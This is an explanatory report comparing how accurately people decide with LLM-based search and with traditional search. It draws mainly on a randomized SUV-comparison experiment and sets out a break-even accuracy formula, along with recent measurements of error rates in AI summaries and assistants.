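# Do People Decide More Accurately with AI Search or with Traditional Search?

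## What is being compared, and what counts as an accurate decision?

In traditional search, a user types a few words into a search engine and gets a ranked list of web pages, each with a link and a short extract. The user opens some of the pages, reads them and works out the answer. Most people looked things up online this way for about 25 years. Search based on large language models (LLMs) spread after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. An LLM is a program that has learned to produce text from an enormous quantity of existing text. In LLM-based search, the user asks the model a question and gets a reply in prose.

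It isn't obvious in advance which kind of search leads to better decisions. In AI search, the model does the reading, comparing and arithmetic, and people make mistakes in all of these. But when the model gets a fact wrong, the user usually sees less information that would reveal the mistake.

Many people now use AI to look things up. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. Six in ten said they read AI summaries, which search engines show alongside links on the results page. About four in ten said they used chatbots to search for information. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said that AI Overviews, Google's AI summaries, had over 2.5 billion monthly users. Google shows them by default, so that number measures exposure more than preference. In *How Generative AI Disrupts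 Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google in December 2025. AI Overviews appeared for 51.5% of the 5,000 queries that best represent what real users type.

### One question, four tools

Suppose someone wants a car that holds a lot of packages but fits into short parking spaces, and is choosing between a Jeep Wrangler and a Hyundai Santa Fe. The better choice is the car with more cargo space per unit of length. This example comes from *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), whose car-choice experiment is the closest thing there is to a direct test of the two kinds of search.

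With a list of links, the buyer needs four measurements (two volumes and two lengths) and then has to do two divisions. Search engine records that Spatharioti and colleagues examined suggest that people often search for one car and one dimension at a time. This is slow, but the buyer can check a good deal along the way. The web address and the publisher's name show whether a figure comes from the manufacturer, a car magazine or an unfamiliar site. Several results on one page show whether different sources agree. The buyer can also open a page to see exactly what the figure measures, for instance whether the cargo volume is the one with the rear seats folded.

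With a model that answers from its training alone, the buyer can ask the whole question in one query. The reply may name only the winner, or it may also show the four measurements and the division, so that the buyer can redo the arithmetic. The buyer can also rephrase the question, or ask for each measurement separately, and see whether the figures stay the same. But these checks all rely on the model's own answers. If it consistently gives the wrong length for the Santa Fe, the buyer won't find the error unless they already know better or check another source.

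A retrieval-augmented tool fetches documents for the query and gives them to the model together with the question before the model writes its answer. The answer usually links to some of those documents, so the buyer can open one and look for the figure, but it offers fewer sources than an ordinary results page. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 11,000 real search queries through several tools. With web search, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, cited a median of three sources, against nine or ten results on Google's first page. It also used tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" 40% less often than it did without web search. Some of the added confidence may be justified, since the model has documents to draw on, but readers lose one of the few signs of doubt they could have noticed.

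A link also doesn't mean that the answer came from the linked page. Spatharioti and colleagues note that an answer's text can disagree with the sources it cites. Part of the reason is that a model given documents still draws on its training. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, rank candidates such as SUVs or law firms using extracts from the web. They then swapped the names of two candidates throughout the extracts. Rankings moved by an average of 2.6 places for well-known candidates and 4.6 for obscure ones, which they think suggests that the model relies on its training for subjects it has seen a lot about. Merely shuffling the order of the extracts moved the rankings almost as far, by 2.3 and 4.2 places, so the evidence lies in the gap between well-known and obscure candidates more than in the effect of the swap. A buyer who opens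 the cited page is therefore checking only some of what went into the answer.

The buyer may not know which of these two kinds of answer they have. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, despite having web access, gave no links for most of their informational and purchase queries until the prompt explicitly asked for a search.

The fourth tool is the results page with an AI summary above the links. Whether the car buyer sees a summary depends partly on how they phrase the query. Grossman and colleagues saw AI Overviews on 86.2% of a set of natural questions, 76.5% of the same questions shortened to keywords, and 17.4% of product keywords that people type into Amazon's shop. When a summary appears, the buyer gets a finished answer with its own citations and, below it, the ordinary results with all the checks that traditional search offers.

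Those results also don't just repeat the summary's sources. For the average query in the same study, only 18% of the pages that appeared in either the summary or the results appeared in both. Huang and colleagues found much more overlap, 68%, when they compared the hundred websites that each cites most across all queries. The summary and the results may draw on many of the same big sites but seldom on the same page for a given question, which would explain both figures. If so, scrolling down gives the buyer a partly independent check, more useful than reading the same page twice but less useful than consulting an unconnected source.

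### What decision accuracy measures

Decision accuracy is the share of decisions that match a correct answer fixed in advance. If 100 people choose between the two cars and 80 pick the one with the higher ratio, decision accuracy is 80%. People who guess at random between two options will be right about 50% of the time, so a group that scores well below 50% has done worse than if it had guessed without looking anything up.

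Real buyers want different things from a car, so the study had to define the right choice in advance. Spatharioti and colleagues told participants to imagine that they ran an urban delivery service and to maximise the ratio of cargo space to length. They defined cargo space as everything behind the driver's seat with all the other seats folded down, and length as the exterior length. With these definitions, each pair of cars has one right choice. This makes the task less realistic, since hardly anyone buys a car on one ratio. Choices about price, comfort or taste have no single correct answer, so researchers have to study them by other means.

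A user can make the right decision after reading an inaccurate answer from the model, or the wrong decision after reading an accurate one. Suppose the user wants the car with the most cargo space relative to its length. Car A has 72 cubic feet of cargo space and is 180 inches long, a ratio of 0.40. Car B has 76 cubic feet and is 200 inches long, a ratio of 0.38, so A is the right choice even though B holds more. If the model wrongly reports A's cargo space as 70 cubic feet, A's ratio drops to 0.39, and a user who follows the answer still chooses A. If it reports 66, the ratio drops to 0.37 and the answer favors B, but the user may suspect an error, look up the figure and choose A. A user may also distrust or misread a correct answer and choose B. Developers usually measure accuracy by testing the model alone, which doesn't show what users do with its answers.

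Satisfaction also needs its own measure, because people can only be unhappy about an error they have noticed. Someone who got a quick, clear but wrong answer may well give the tool the highest rating. Spatharioti and colleagues asked participants to rate their search experience and the reliability of the results on five-point scales, and recorded these ratings separately from the participants' choices.

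Learning is what the person knows afterwards. A buyer can pick the right car and forget both measurements within an hour, or learn a lot about SUVs from an afternoon of reading and still get the division wrong. A study of what people remember can therefore favour one tool while a study of their decisions favours the other.

### Comparisons that are hard for the model

How well LLM-based search performs in an experiment depends heavily on which questions the researchers include. In this report, a routine comparison is a choice between options whose facts the model usually reports correctly, and a hard comparison is one that researchers selected because the model tends to get it wrong. Spatharioti and colleagues call these "easy" and "challenging", and sorted them by automatically testing the model with a range of reasonable prompts before any participant saw a task.

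"Hard" here means hard for the model, not complicated. The comparison isn't necessarily harder for a person with a list of links, who finds the cargo space of one SUV much as they find that of another. A hard comparison can look exactly like a routine one, and users generally can't tell which they are facing. The definition therefore doesn't support the conclusion that people should use AI for simple questions and do the complicated ones themselves.

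The label also applies only to a particular model at a particular time. The car-choice experiment used GPT-3.5 in the spring of 2023, and a comparison that was hard for GPT-3.5 may be routine for a 2026 model. Even a single model that tends to get a comparison wrong may answer some users correctly, by chance or because they worded the question differently. Decision accuracy on a hard comparison therefore depends on both how many users saw a wrong answer and what those users did about it. To separate the two, researchers need a record of what each participant asked and what the model answered.

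Overreliance is accepting the model's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting the model's answer when it is right. In a choice between two cars, either error means choosing the wrong car. With more options, a user can avoid both errors and still choose wrongly, by rejecting the model's wrong answer and then picking another wrong option.

Overreliance and underreliance both depend on whether the answer was correct, which the user doesn't know at the time. Someone who accepts everything the model writes overrelies only when it is wrong and never underrelies, and the reverse is true of someone who rejects everything. So if users become more suspicious of all answers, they overrely less but underrely more, and whether that helps overall depends on how often the model is wrong. To reduce both errors at once, users have to be more suspicious of wrong answers than of right ones,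 which requires some evidence of which answers are wrong.

### Why the tool has to be assigned at random

People who already use AI search differ from those who use traditional search, so comparing their decisions, though easy, wouldn't isolate the effect of the tool. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 66% of US adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Use was also higher among people with upper incomes (66%) than among those with lower incomes (41%). If chatbot users chose better cars, the reason might be the tool, or it might be their age or income. The bias can also run the other way. Worry about accuracy was one of the main reasons people gave for not using chatbots, behind lack of interest, so people who use only traditional search may include more of those who check information whatever tool they use. People also bring different questions to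 each tool. Kanchwala, in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, reports Pichai's statement that queries in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, are about three times as long as traditional searches.

Random assignment deals with all of this at once. The researchers let chance decide which participant gets which tool and draw everyone's tasks from the same set. The two groups will then be alike on average in age, income, carefulness and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If one group decides better by more than chance would explain, the tool is the cause. However, some participants get a tool they would never have picked for the job, and in most designs nobody can start with one tool and switch to the other when something looks odd, as people do at home. Such an experiment measures how a tool affects the average participant's decisions, which may differ from how well people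 decide with the tools they choose for themselves.

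## What happened when people compared cars with each tool?

In the spring of 2023, Spatharioti and colleagues recruited 90 people in the United States and randomly assigned them to use either traditional or LLM-based search. Participants imagined running a delivery service and tried to pick the SUV with the higher ratio of cargo space to length from each of five pairs. The two groups did about equally well on the first four pairs, which were routine comparisons. On the fifth, which was harder, 93% of the people using traditional search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using LLM-based search.

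### How the experiment worked

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All had at least 2,500 approved tasks, an approval rate of 99% or more, and the site's own "Masters" qualification. Each received $4. The researchers collected no demographic information, so it's impossible to tell from the results whether older or better-educated users, for example, handled the tools differently.

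One group used a traditional search engine based on Microsoft's Bing. The other used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which replied in prose from its training alone. The researchers gave both groups a short tutorial on their tool but didn't tell them what technology it used. Everyone had an on-screen notepad and could look back at earlier results. They had to search at least once per pair and could search up to ten times.

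The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to find facts about vehicles, do arithmetic and show its work. They had at first left out the request to show its work because they feared that a lot of numbers would confuse people. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same study, explains that they soon added it because users could notice contradictions, and learn what a normal measurement looks like, only if they could see the numbers. Showing the numbers therefore gave people some chance of catching a wrong figure.

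Two other settings affect how to read the results. The tool kept no memory of earlier queries, so users had to write a complete question each time and couldn't follow up with "and with the seats down?" The researchers also removed the randomness chatbots normally have, so the same query always produced exactly the same reply.

Each participant's first four pairs were random pairings of eight popular SUVs. The fifth pair was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. An SUV has at least two cargo figures, one for the space behind the rear seats and a larger one with those seats folded down. The task required the larger figure, but GPT-3.5 tended to give the smaller one for the 4Runner.

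### Routine pairs took half the time

| | Traditional search | LLM-based search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the four routine pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the hard pair | 93% | 47% |
| Time per pair | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per pair | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Complexity of queries (1 to 5) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Rating of the search experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The three-point difference on routine pairs could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33), but the study could also have missed a real difference of a few points. The 95% confidence intervals, which give the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, run from 83% to 97% for traditional search and from 89% to 98% for LLM-based search.

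The difference in speed is much clearer. LLM users were faster from the first pair onwards, and their times varied less from person to person. Both groups were slowest on the first pair, when they were still learning the task and the tool.

The researchers measured a query's complexity by counting how many elements of the problem it contained, out of two cars, two dimensions, and the calculation of the ratio. A query for the length of one car scores 2, and the whole question scores 5. Most LLM queries scored either 2 or 5, so people tended to ask for one measurement or for everything. Average complexity in the LLM group started above 3 and rose over the first few pairs, while in the traditional search group it started above 2 and fell. LLM users were learning to ask the tool to do more of the problem, which worked well for four pairs.

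Looking up each measurement separately with traditional search would take four queries, but people most often made two, because many found web pages that listed both cars' measurements together. This surprised the researchers, because fewer than one in 250 queries about top-selling SUVs in Bing's 2022 records named two cars. They suspect that the experiment encouraged people to try more complex searches than usual, which worked because comparison pages exist for popular cars. People comparing products without such pages would probably take longer with traditional search, so LLM-based search could have a larger speed advantage.

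LLM users also enjoyed the search much more. *Comparing User Behavior in Information Retrieval Using Traditional Search Engines and LLMs*, a master's thesis by Khodakov at Delft University of Technology, compared the search engine DuckDuckGo with Grok 4.3, a newer model than GPT-3.5. Participants had to find a former student's thesis and identify the conditions of apples from photographs. Those with the LLM again finished faster, typed fewer queries and were more satisfied. But both groups got too few answers right to show which tool was more accurate.

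### What the 51 LLM users saw on the hard pair

The search records show that users weren't guessing, although an accuracy of 47% makes it look that way. Spatharioti and colleagues checked what each of the 51 LLM users had asked about the fifth pair and what the model had replied.

| Queries on the hard pair | Users | Got a wrong answer and chose wrongly | Got correct answers and chose correctly |
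|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 23 | 7 |
| Two | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Four or more | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 51 | 27 | 24 |

All 24 people who got correct information chose the right car, and all 27 who got wrong information chose the wrong one. So the 47% accuracy rate equals the share of users to whom the model gave correct information.

Whether a user got the error depended largely on how they worded the question. Most of the 23 people who asked once and chose wrongly had pasted the central question from the instructions into the search box. Most of the seven who asked once and chose correctly had worded it themselves. Because identical queries produced identical replies, many of the 23 probably read the same wrong answer. The 47% therefore reflects how many people pasted the question as well as how error-prone the model was. If the instructions had been an image, with no text to copy, the figure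 might have been quite different.

The model never gave a wrong answer to the 11 people who asked four or more questions, so checking can't explain why they were right. Some of them may have asked for the problem's four measurements one at a time, which could have kept the error from appearing. The experiment can't establish this, because participants chose how many queries to make, and those who asked more may also have worded their questions more carefully.

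None of the 27 people who got a wrong answer asked about the same car and measurement again, including the four who made two queries. In *Augmenting Human Cognition and Decision Making with AI*, a talk about the study, Hofman said that people "basically didn't notice" the model's mistake. The sample is too small to rule out that a few users in a larger group would notice. Even if one in ten users recovered from such an error, a sample of 27 would include none of them about 6% of the time.

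The two groups also gave their tools high and nearly identical average ratings for reliability (p = 0.91). The researchers take this as a sign that LLM users were unaware of the errors, but the ratings are weaker evidence of that than the search records. Participants rated the results once, after all five pairs, and almost half of the LLM group had seen no error on the fifth. Someone who slightly doubted one answer could still have rated the tool highly overall. In written comments, people who rated the LLM tool as highly reliable noted that it needed very specific search terms, while those who rated it lower complained that it gave no sources.

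### How one measurement reversed the choice

The researchers don't name the car they paired with the 4Runner in this experiment. In their second experiment, which tested coloured warnings on doubtful figures, they paired the 4Runner with the 2020 GMC Terrain, and they describe the model's error as generally similar. The dimensions of these two cars show how the error works.

Autoblog's *2020 Toyota 4Runner SR5 4dr 4x2* lists a length of 190.2 inches, a luggage capacity of 47.2 cubic feet and a maximum cargo capacity of 89.7 cubic feet. Toyota's *2021 4Runner* lists the same three figures for the next model year. Autoblog's *2020 GMC Terrain SL Front-wheel Drive* lists 182.3 inches, 29.6 cubic feet and 63.3 cubic feet for the same measurements. Kelley Blue Book, a car-valuation company, confirms that the 29.6 cubic feet is the space behind the Terrain's rear seats and the 63.3 is the space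 with them folded.

| Car and position of the rear seats | Cargo space (cubic feet) | Length (inches) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4Runner, seats folded | 89.7 | 190.2 | 0.472 |
| Terrain, seats folded | 63.3 | 182.3 | 0.347 |
| 4Runner, seats up | 47.2 | 190.2 | 0.248 |
| Terrain, seats up | 29.6 | 182.3 | 0.162 |

With the seats folded in both cars, as the task required, the 4Runner has the higher ratio, 0.472 to 0.347. If the model uses the seats-up figure for the 4Runner and the seats-folded figure for the Terrain, the 4Runner's ratio falls to 0.248 and the Terrain wins. The model appears to have made this calculation at least once. Spatharioti and colleagues give 47.2 and 0.248 as their two examples of the numbers they coloured in the second experiment.

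The mistake led people to choose the wrong car because the model measured the two cars' cargo space in different ways, which is hard to notice in a reply that gives only one cargo figure for each. If the model had made the same mistake for both cars, it would not have changed which one was better. With the seats up in both, the 4Runner still wins, by 0.248 to 0.162.

Users could also have chosen correctly despite a fairly large error in the model's answer. The 4Runner needs 0.347 × 190.2, or about 66 cubic feet, of cargo space to match the Terrain's ratio, so the model could have understated its cargo space by up to 23 cubic feet, about 26%, and users who followed the answer would still have picked the right car. The seats-up figure is 42.5 cubic feet too low, or 47%, which is enough to lead them to the wrong one. An error in the length would hardly have mattered, because the 4Runner would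 have to be over 258 inches long, more than 21 feet, before the Terrain beat it. But if two cars had nearly equal ratios, an error of 1% or 2% could change which one users picked. The same error rate can therefore cause many wrong decisions or few, depending on how close the options are.

The mistake is easy to make. Toyota labels the 47.2 simply "Cargo capacity" and the 89.7 "Cargo capacity rear seat down". According to a press document for the 2022 model, Toyota (2021), a sliding cargo deck reduces these volumes to 46.3 and 88.8, and only 9.0 cubic feet remain with the optional third row of seats in place. The training data of a model that learned from pages like these would contain several figures for the same car's cargo space.

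A person reading the same pages could pick the wrong line too, but the pages show both figures close together, which prompts the reader to ask which one the task calls for. This may be why nearly everyone with traditional search got the fifth pair right, though the researchers didn't test that explanation. A prose answer could also show the alternatives. In May 2023, Spatharioti and colleagues asked Bing's chat-based search for the cargo space of a Jeep Wrangler, and it gave four figures, for the two- and four-door versions with the seats up and down.

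An attentive user could have spotted the error from the numbers alone, but only by remembering earlier figures or knowing a good deal about cars. In the reply, the 4Runner was 8 inches longer than the Terrain but 16 cubic feet smaller inside, which is odd, though not impossible for two SUVs of different shapes. The researchers describe the 4Runner's figure as abnormally small, and by the fifth pair participants had seen several seats-folded figures for other cars.

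### How far the result can be trusted

All the evidence about wrong answers comes from one pair of cars. The difference between the groups on this pair is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), but we can't tell from it what would happen on other hard comparisons, because the experiment tested many people on only one such question. The LLM group might have scored close to zero if the model had failed on this pair however people phrased the question, or 90% if it had failed only on one unusual wording. So the result doesn't show that LLM users get about half of all hard comparisons right.

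The finding that people followed the answer they got should carry over better to other questions, because it doesn't depend on how often the model erred. However, the model's error here was a real measurement of the right car, but not the measurement the task required. Users might well catch a less plausible error, such as a cargo space of 900 cubic feet.

The hard pair also always came last, after four pairs on which the tool had usually been right. The researchers put it there deliberately because earlier work suggested that people rely on a system more after it has started well. People who use a fairly reliable tool in ordinary life also meet most of its errors after a run of good answers. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the overreliance came from the earlier good answers. Someone whose first answer contained a visible mistake might have checked the later ones.

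#### Pay and effort

Spatharioti and colleagues paid each participant $4, with no bonus for accuracy. At the average speeds, five pairs took about 17 minutes with traditional search and 8 minutes with the LLM, not counting the tutorial and the survey. A participant who spent a few more minutes checking an answer would have earned less per hour. Someone about to spend their own money on a car has far more reason to check.

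Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that a bonus might have led people to try harder, but argue that it might also have led them to ignore the instructions and look up the answer outside the experiment, which would have made the comparison between the tools less reliable. They also consider that some people may have misread the task and thought they were supposed to report whatever the tool answered. Because the researchers assigned people to the tools at random, careless and confused participants should be about equally common in both groups. The researchers expect that better incentives would change the total amount of overreliance, but that the difference between the tools would remain.

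Random assignment only partly addresses this objection, because carelessness has different effects with each tool. A careless user with a list of links still has to find some measurements before comparing the cars, while a careless user with the LLM can paste in the question and copy the answer, which is right on routine pairs and wrong on the hard one. Low effort would therefore produce the results the researchers observed, with similar accuracy on the first four pairs and a large gap on the fifth. The gap would still be real, since people also search carelessly at home, but it could be much smaller when the decision matters to them.

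Some evidence suggests that the participants were at least moderately engaged. They got more than nine in ten routine pairs right, and the researchers found their written comments thoughtful. In the second experiment, which also paid no bonus, people who saw warnings on doubtful figures asked more follow-up questions, so participants like these were willing to check when they were shown where to look.

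#### A tool without links or conversation

Most people who search with an LLM in 2026 can ask follow-up questions and often get links to sources, but the experimental tool offered neither. Spatharioti and colleagues left out follow-up questions so that the two groups would differ in the kind of answer they got and little else. They couldn't include links because no company yet offered outside developers a model that could search the web and cite what it found. GPT-3.5 was the most advanced OpenAI model they could build on.

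The lack of source links and follow-up questions made errors harder to correct. A user who doubted a figure could only ask the same model again in a new query. But links and follow-up questions help only people who think to check, and none of the 27 misled users asked again to check their answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether links would have kept most of them from being misled.

The researchers also accept that choosing between two given cars is only a small part of how people shop. They didn't test other parts, but they expect LLM-based search to have an even greater advantage when people are still working out what they want, because it can answer open-ended questions and combine information.

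#### The missing participants

Spatharioti and colleagues recruited 90 people, but their results appear to cover only 80. The analysis of decision times has 78 degrees of freedom, which normally means 80 people when comparing two groups. Since 51 of them used the LLM, that would leave 29 who used traditional search.

The accuracy figures also suggest that 29 people compared the hard pair with traditional search. If 27 of them chose correctly, their accuracy was 93%, and the odds of a correct choice were 27 to 2 with traditional search and 24 to 27 with the LLM. The natural logarithm of the LLM odds divided by the traditional search odds is −2.72, which matches the reported effect of the LLM. Counts of 26 out of 28 and 28 out of 30 also round to 93%, but they would give −2.68 and −2.76.

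The researchers don't explain what happened to the other ten people or why the groups were so unequal. If a fair coin had assigned the 80 people, a split at least as uneven as 51 to 29 would happen about one time in fifty. The researchers may have deliberately put more people in the LLM group, or more people may have quit the traditional search group, where the task took twice as long for the same pay. If all ten dropouts had started in that group, the original split would have been 51 to 39, which would not be unusual.

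Uneven dropout can undo random assignment, because the groups are no longer alike if the least patient people leave one and stay in the other. But the ten people who dropped out are too few to explain the result on the hard pair. The gap would be smallest if all ten had been using traditional search and would have chosen the wrong car. Accuracy with traditional search would then have been 27 out of 39, or 69%, still 22 points above the LLM group.

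The result on routine pairs is less secure. If ten people who would have guessed left the traditional group, including them would have lowered that group's accuracy from 92% to about 81%, well below the LLM group's 95%. The speed advantage could also be understated if the people who left were slower. Either kind of dropout would mean the experiment underestimates how much LLM-based search helps when the model's information is correct.

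## How often must the AI be right before it is the better tool?

Everyone who used LLM-based search on the hard car pair chose the car that the model's answer supported. If people always did this, their decisions would be as accurate as the model, and LLM-based search would be the better tool whenever the model was right more often than people using traditional search. But some people reject correct answers and some catch wrong ones, so how accurate the AI must be also depends on its users. Spatharioti and colleagues didn't calculate this threshold, but it can be found with a few lines of algebra.

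### The break-even formula

The calculation needs four numbers, each a share between 0 and 1:

- *p*, the model's accuracy, is the share of decisions on which the model's answer points to the right option.
- *a*, the uptake rate, is the share of users who decide correctly when the model's answer is right.
- *r*, the recovery rate, is the share of users who decide correctly although the model's answer is wrong.
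- *s* is the decision accuracy of people who use traditional search on the same questions.

Someone using LLM-based search can reach the right decision in two ways. The model can be right and the user can follow it, which happens with probability p × a. Or the model can be wrong and the user can decide correctly anyway, which happens with probability (1 − p) × r. Adding the two gives:

decision accuracy with LLM-based search = p × a + (1 − p) × r

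The tools are equally good when this equals s. Solving for p gives the break-even accuracy:

break-even accuracy = (s − r) / (a − r)

People decide better with LLM-based search if the model is right more often than this threshold. The formula assumes that users do better with right answers than with wrong ones (a > r). If a is smaller than s, the threshold is above 100%, and people would decide less accurately with even a perfect model than with traditional search, because too many of them would reject or misread its answers.

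An answer counts as right here if it points to the right option, even if it contains a mistake.

| Case | Uptake (a) | Recovery (r) | Traditional search (s) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard car pair | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 93% |
| Some users catch errors | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 94% |
| Traditional search also works badly | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 59% |

The first row uses the results from the hard car pair. When everyone follows the model, the break-even accuracy equals the accuracy of traditional search. Spatharioti and colleagues measured that only roughly, with a 95% confidence interval from 76% to 98%, so the true break-even accuracy could lie anywhere in that range. The recovery rate of zero is also uncertain, since it comes from 27 people, but this matters less because a true recovery rate of 10% would lower the break-even accuracy by only one point, to 92%.

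The values in the other two rows are made up. In the second, the model has to be slightly more accurate than before, even though three in ten users see through a wrong answer, because 3% of users go wrong despite a correct one. A model that is right 94% of the time gives about 16 right answers for every wrong one, so a one-point drop in the share of users who follow correct answers loses as many good decisions as a 16-point rise in the share who catch wrong answers would add. If users caught 30% of errors and followed every correct answer, 90% accuracy would be enough. A general warning to distrust AI could therefore make decisions worse if it led people to reject even a few more correct answers.

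In the third row, people using links get only 60% of decisions right, perhaps because the useful pages are hard to find or understand. A model that is right 59% of the time is then good enough. Suppose a model that is right 80% of the time serves both the first and third groups of users. In the first group, 80% decide correctly, 13 points fewer than with traditional search, while in the third, 78% do, which is 18 points more. So we can't tell which tool is better from the model's accuracy alone.

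### How many hard questions are too many?

People don't meet only hard comparisons, so the overall result depends on the mix. In the car experiment, LLM-based search was 3 points more accurate on routine pairs and 46 points less accurate on the hard pair. If h is the share of comparisons that are hard, the gains and losses cancel out when

3 × (1 − h) = 46 × h

which gives h = 3/49, or about 6%. By these estimates, traditional search becomes the better tool once more than about one comparison in 16 is hard.

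This figure is very uncertain because it depends on the three-point advantage on routine comparisons, which could easily be due to chance. If the true advantage is zero, any share of hard comparisons makes LLM-based search the worse tool. An advantage of one point would put the limit at 2%, and an advantage of five points would put it at 10%. The ten people missing from the results could matter even more. If they had all left the traditional search group and would otherwise have guessed, the advantage on routine comparisons would be about 14 points, the gap on the hard pair would shrink to 35 points, and LLM-based search would be the better tool until about 28% of comparisons were hard.

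The size of the loss on hard comparisons is just as uncertain, because it comes from one pair of cars. The limit would be 3% if every LLM user had chosen wrongly on that pair, and 50% if 90% had chosen correctly.

The 6% limit is less reliable than the broader asymmetry, which is that the AI can add little accuracy where traditional search already works well but can lose a lot. People using traditional search got 92.3% of routine pairs right, so even if the AI were always right on those pairs and users always trusted it, accuracy could rise by at most 7.7 points. With the same 46-point loss on hard pairs, that would raise the limit only to 14%.

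### How often AI search is wrong now

GPT-3.5's error rate in 2023 is weak evidence of how often today's tools are wrong. Researchers have since tested AI summaries and assistants on very different sets of questions and found very different error rates.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test that Oumi, an AI company, ran at the request of the New York Times. The test used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions for testing models. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested Google on 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, another OpenAI test set, for which doctors wrote marking criteria for each question. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used 55,393 searches trending on Google, 13.7% of which produced an AI summary. In 2025, OpenAI measured errors in ChatGPT's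 answers to its own users, with web browsing switched on.

| Tool and date | Questions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews, early 2026 | 1,609 questions from SimpleQA | 9% of summaries gave the wrong answer |
| AI Overviews, September 2026 | 861 health questions with a general check for errors | 6.6% of summaries failed the check |
| AI Overviews, September 2026 | 2,065 health questions for which doctors had named a specific wrong or harmful claim to avoid | 22.2% of summaries made such a claim |
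| AI Overviews, March and April 2026 | Trending searches | 11.0% of claims lacked support in the cited pages |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5, August 2025 | Users' own conversations | 4.8% of answers had a major error with the reasoning model, 11.6% with the main model |

The two health figures come from different checks of the same summaries. The general check was lenient, since 28% of the summaries that passed it still made a claim that doctors had specifically warned against, such as recommending blood tests every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. The 22.2% comes only from questions where doctors had foreseen a particular mistake. These questions are somewhat like the hard car pair, because someone picked out a likely error in advance, although the doctors did so without testing Google's model. The error rate on everyday health searches could therefore be well below 22%.

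The figure for trending searches measures whether a summary agrees with its sources, not whether it is true. A summary can repeat a false claim from a cited page, or add a true fact that no cited page mentions. In 7.0% of claims, the cited pages didn't mention the fact, and in 4.1% they contradicted it or disagreed with each other. One summary described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, while its sources described a flyby. Xu and colleagues didn't collect social media pages, which may have supported some of the claims. If those pages supported every claim they could have, 5.3% of claims would still be unsupported. About half of the searches were about sport, so the average may be of little use to a car buyer.

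OpenAI's figures best reflect the questions people actually ask. They also show how quickly error rates can fall, since GPT-4o, an older model, made a major error in 20.6% of its answers. But the figures are the company's own and more than a year old, and OpenAI has released several models since.

AI Overviews have improved too. According to Search Engine Land, their accuracy in Oumi's test rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026. Between those dates, Google replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2, with Gemini 3. On the 158 questions where Webb could compare the two versions directly, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%.

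These numbers can't be compared directly with the break-even accuracies above, because they come from different questions. The 93% that the hard car pair requires is how accurately people compared two cars using a list of links, and none of these tests had people answer the same questions that way. SimpleQA's questions are difficult, and people using links might get far fewer than 93% of them right. If so, AI Overviews' 91% would be enough, even though it is just below 93% and the GPT-5 reasoning model's 95% is above it. To find out whether either AI is accurate enough, researchers would have to measure p and s on the same questions.

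An error in an answer also doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company Empirank checked 182 businesses recommended by OpenAI's assistant. Empirank found 24 incorrect claims and couldn't confirm another 479. We don't know which errors would change the choice, so we can't use the one-in-nine rate to calculate p.

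### Why a test score isn't the accuracy users get

#### The same question in different words

The model's accuracy depends partly on its users, because they word the questions. On the hard car pair, testers would have concluded that GPT-3.5 always failed if they had pasted in the instructions, as many participants did, and that it always succeeded if they had used only the successful rewordings. Most tests word each question only one way, so they can miss this effect.

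Current tools are also sensitive to wording. Grossman and colleagues made trivial changes to 200 queries, such as replacing "what is" with "what's", writing out an abbreviation, or adding a question mark. They scored how similar the lists of sources were before and after, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), giving more weight to the top of the list. AI Overviews scored 0.49 after an edit and 0.69 when the researchers ran the same query twice. Google's ordinary results changed less, scoring 0.74 and 0.86 respectively.

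When the sources changed more, the text of the summary usually did too (r = 0.62). Grossman and colleagues didn't check whether correct answers became wrong, so their results show how wording could affect accuracy but not how often it does. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Jang and others, which found that rephrasing a question without changing its meaning affected the quality of retrieval-augmented answers.

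#### Who chose the questions

People who build tests tend to prefer difficult questions, because a test that every model passes can't show which is better. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that the error rates from one set of safety tests "are not representative of average production traffic", because it built the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly. Google made a similar objection to Oumi's test. According to The Decoder, Google said the test had "serious holes", arguing that people don't search for things like SimpleQA's questions and that some of the answers in the set are wrong.

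Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three points on a version of SimpleQA that Google fact-checked itself. This answers the complaint about wrong answers well, but not the other complaint, because the checked version is made up of about a quarter of the original questions. Oumi narrowed the set further by scoring a summary only if every citation pointed to a specific passage that it could find on the page. Summaries that meet this condition may be better or worse than the rest.

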